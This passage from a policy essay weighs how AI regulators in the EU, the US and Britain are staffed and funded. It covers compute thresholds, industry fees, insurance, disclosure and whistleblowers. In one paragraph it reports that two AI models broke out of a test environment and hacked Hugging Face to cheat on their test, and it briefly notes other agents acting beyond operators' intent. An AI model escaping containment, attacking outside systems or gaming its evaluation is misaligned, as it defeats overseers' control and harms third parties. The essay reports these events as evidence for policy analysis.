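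National governments are further behind. They are supposed to police most high-risk systems and had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact. Only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives the others time to catch up, but a company that breaks those rules in 2028 may still face a capable regulator in some countries and hardly any in others.

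### The American testing center

The American counterpart opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center, part of the Commerce Department, develops tests and standards and evaluates new models.

The center's budget is about $15 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. This includes $10 million from Congress for 2026 and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP listed the tasks, estimated how many people each would need after talking to organizations that test AI, and assumed that most of these people would cost about $350,000 each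 a year, including overheads.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support, at one person for every six technical staff | $8.7 million |
| Other overheads, at 10 percent | $6.1 million |
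| Outside contracts (10 percent) and computing (8 percent) | $12.0 million |
| Total | $78.8 million |

The first four figures are IFP's, and the rest follow from the ratios it gives. The total is slightly below $84 million, but the gap is small for an estimate of this kind. The first four items would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each.

The estimate gives the cost of the whole list of tasks but doesn't show whether each task is worth doing. IFP also estimated that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. This would pay for basic tests of the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The other $58 million in the full estimate would pay for more frequent and thorough tests, closer work with intelligence agencies, and a bigger role in international standards. Some of that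 may be excellent value, but Congress would need to know what each part of the spending adds, as Bland and colleagues advised for biosecurity.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. The comparison is a weak argument for more funding, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

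The center also has problems that another $69 million would not fix, including a lack of stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

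### The British institute and the chip inspectors

Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer attributes its faster growth to higher pay, freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy, and willingness to hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even spread over several years, that is large compared with the American center's budget.

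The institute has an advantage over Brussels in staff, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. Its staff and Brussels's legal powers would be more useful if they were combined.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, is larger than any of these bodies. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That budget also has to cover controls on many other goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, noted that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The width of that range suggests that the bureau knows little about what happens to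 chips after they leave the country.

### Computing power as a filter

A regulator with a few dozen experts cannot examine every AI model, so legislators have used the computing power used in training as a filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission, providers of such models must notify it, evaluate the models, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

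Targeting models by the computing power used to train them takes little staff time or money. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and a regulator can often check the claim against the size of the company's data centers. The models that took the most computing power also tend to be the most capable, so this filter directs staff to the models that could cause the largest losses.

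But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model with a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and with 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train models above the line, many of them less capable than the best models of their day. The filter then misses some dangerous models and uses staff time on harmless ones.

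A threshold based on computing power also misses small models trained for one dangerous purpose, such as designing viruses, and models that become more capable after training because someone gives them better tools. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, but only if it knows about the model.

### A few large developers

A regulator can also narrow its task by concentrating on a few companies. If the AI Office divided 36 people evenly among 30 providers, each provider would get slightly more than one. If it assigned 24 people to the six largest providers, each of those would get four, and the other 24 providers would share the remaining 12 people.

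That is probably right if an expert's visit removes about the same share of the risk everywhere, as seemed roughly true of OSHA's inspections. It may not be true of AI developers. The largest ones employ their own safety researchers and have already published safety policies, so an outside team might change less there than at a smaller company that has barely started work on safety. The regulator could set aside some staff time for smaller companies and compare what it finds there with what it finds at the largest ones.

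### Complaints and incidents

Regulators also rely on others to report problems. The Commission has opened a complaints channel for the public, a whistleblower tool, and a complaints channel for businesses that build products on another company's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints rather than systematic checks, at least while the team remains this small.

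Complaints give the regulator information it would otherwise have to pay to collect, but they are skewed toward harms that people notice. A business will complain if its supplier's documentation is missing, but it has no way of knowing whether the supplier skipped a test for biological dangers.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. According to Stan, it was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's systems. The incident exposed another gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the AI Office could act, as Uuk reports. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post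 (高).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed their incidents, and both received further questions in November. A developer that failed to notice a similar escape, or kept quiet about it, would have received none. Incident reports are therefore a poor basis for choosing which companies to examine unless the regulator also checks some that report nothing.

### What the money has bought so far

The number of requests the AI Office has sent and the number of models the testing bodies have examined don't measure how much harm was prevented. To estimate that, someone would have to show that a company changed its model or safeguards because of the regulator, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. By late November, the EU had held its enforcement powers for less than four months and was still gathering information.

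The British institute has at least published findings that governments can use. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete in the institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models substantially exceeded that trend (Narayan, 2026). Banks and hospitals that heed this warning can repair their systems sooner, though nobody has measured how many have done so. Testing also carries some risk, because the institute was among the organizations that reported AI agents acting beyond what their operators intended.

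Raising the American center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost an extra $69 million a year. To break even, the increase would have to prevent only one incident the size of the $5 billion CrowdStrike failure every 72 years, or lower the annual probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by only 1 in 14,500.

Those are low thresholds, but they count only the government's own spending and leave out any delay to useful products. There is no evidence yet on whether the center would meet them. It cannot block a release, so its chance of success depends on whether companies and other agencies act on what it finds. It has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell what it has found, let alone whether anyone has acted on it.

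### Charging the industry

A government that cannot find the money elsewhere can charge the companies it supervises. If six developers split the $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million a year. The longest relevant precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since the early 1990s. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

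The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to meet deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to GAO. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew.

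But the deadlines may have led to more safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, compared with drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The fees also expire every five years, and the FDA negotiates their terms with the industry before Congress renews them. The FDA would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if the talks failed, which gives it a reason to keep the companies content.

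An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by charging an annual levy that is not tied to any promise of speed. The EU charges the largest online platforms such a levy under a separate law, but it caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The same formula would exempt any AI developer whose spending on data centers put it at a loss, however dangerous its models were. A levy based on revenue or computing power would be harder to escape.

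IFP suggests other sources of money for the American center. The Commerce Department could shift funds within the $1.1 billion account that pays for its standards laboratories, which would leave less for their other research. Congress could also create a foundation through which companies and charities support the center's work. Gifts are riskier than a compulsory fee, because a company can stop giving after an unwelcome test result.

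### Hiring outsiders and requiring insurance

Private auditors can add people faster than a government can hire them. The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors' work depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has invited bids for outside technical help, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. The office picks and pays the contractor, which avoids the worst conflict of interest, though the contractor may still hope to work for the developers later. Contracting also does not create new experts, because auditing firms recruit from the same small group as the regulator and the developers.

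Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to monitor AI developers. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but the company's expected loss by only $10 million, so the company would skip it.

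If the law made the company insure the other $80 billion, and the premium matched the risk, halving the risk would also cut the premium by $40 million, which would make the safeguard worth buying. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, the company would save $15 million in total and would still not buy it.

The example assumes that the insurer can see whether the safeguard works. If it can't, insurance makes things worse through moral hazard, because a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases of both outcomes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced their premiums to attract customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

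Trout argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt people other than the developer's customers, because developers face little market penalty for these. He proposes that governments require developers to buy insurance for catastrophes only, from a single specialized insurer that the major developers would ideally own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance company, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

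The main costs would be the premiums and the insurer's staff, and developers would probably pass some of these costs on to customers. Insurance would give developers the least incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because no insurer is likely to promise to pay a trillion dollars and none can price human extinction.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Disclosure laws leave most of the work to companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties (LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*). SB 53 also requires them to regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is useful because a model caused damage during testing last summer.

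Publishing a framework costs little for a company that already has one. But the company largely decides what its framework promises, so it can comply with the law by keeping modest promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, similarly objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for staff who can check claims about computing power and test results. Disclosure therefore saves a regulator money on gathering information, but the regulator must still pay to check it.

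Whistleblowers can do some of the checking. An engineer who knows that a company skipped a test can save investigators months of work. Most of the regulator's work is then sorting the reports. If the Commission's channels brought in 500 reports a year and each took two days to assess, assessing them would occupy five full-time people, or a seventh of a team of 36.

People will use these channels only if they expect protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked the Commission for stronger safeguards for outsiders who provide information. In such a small industry, a company may be able to guess who talked even if the regulator never names anyone. Whistleblowers also can't report a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed.
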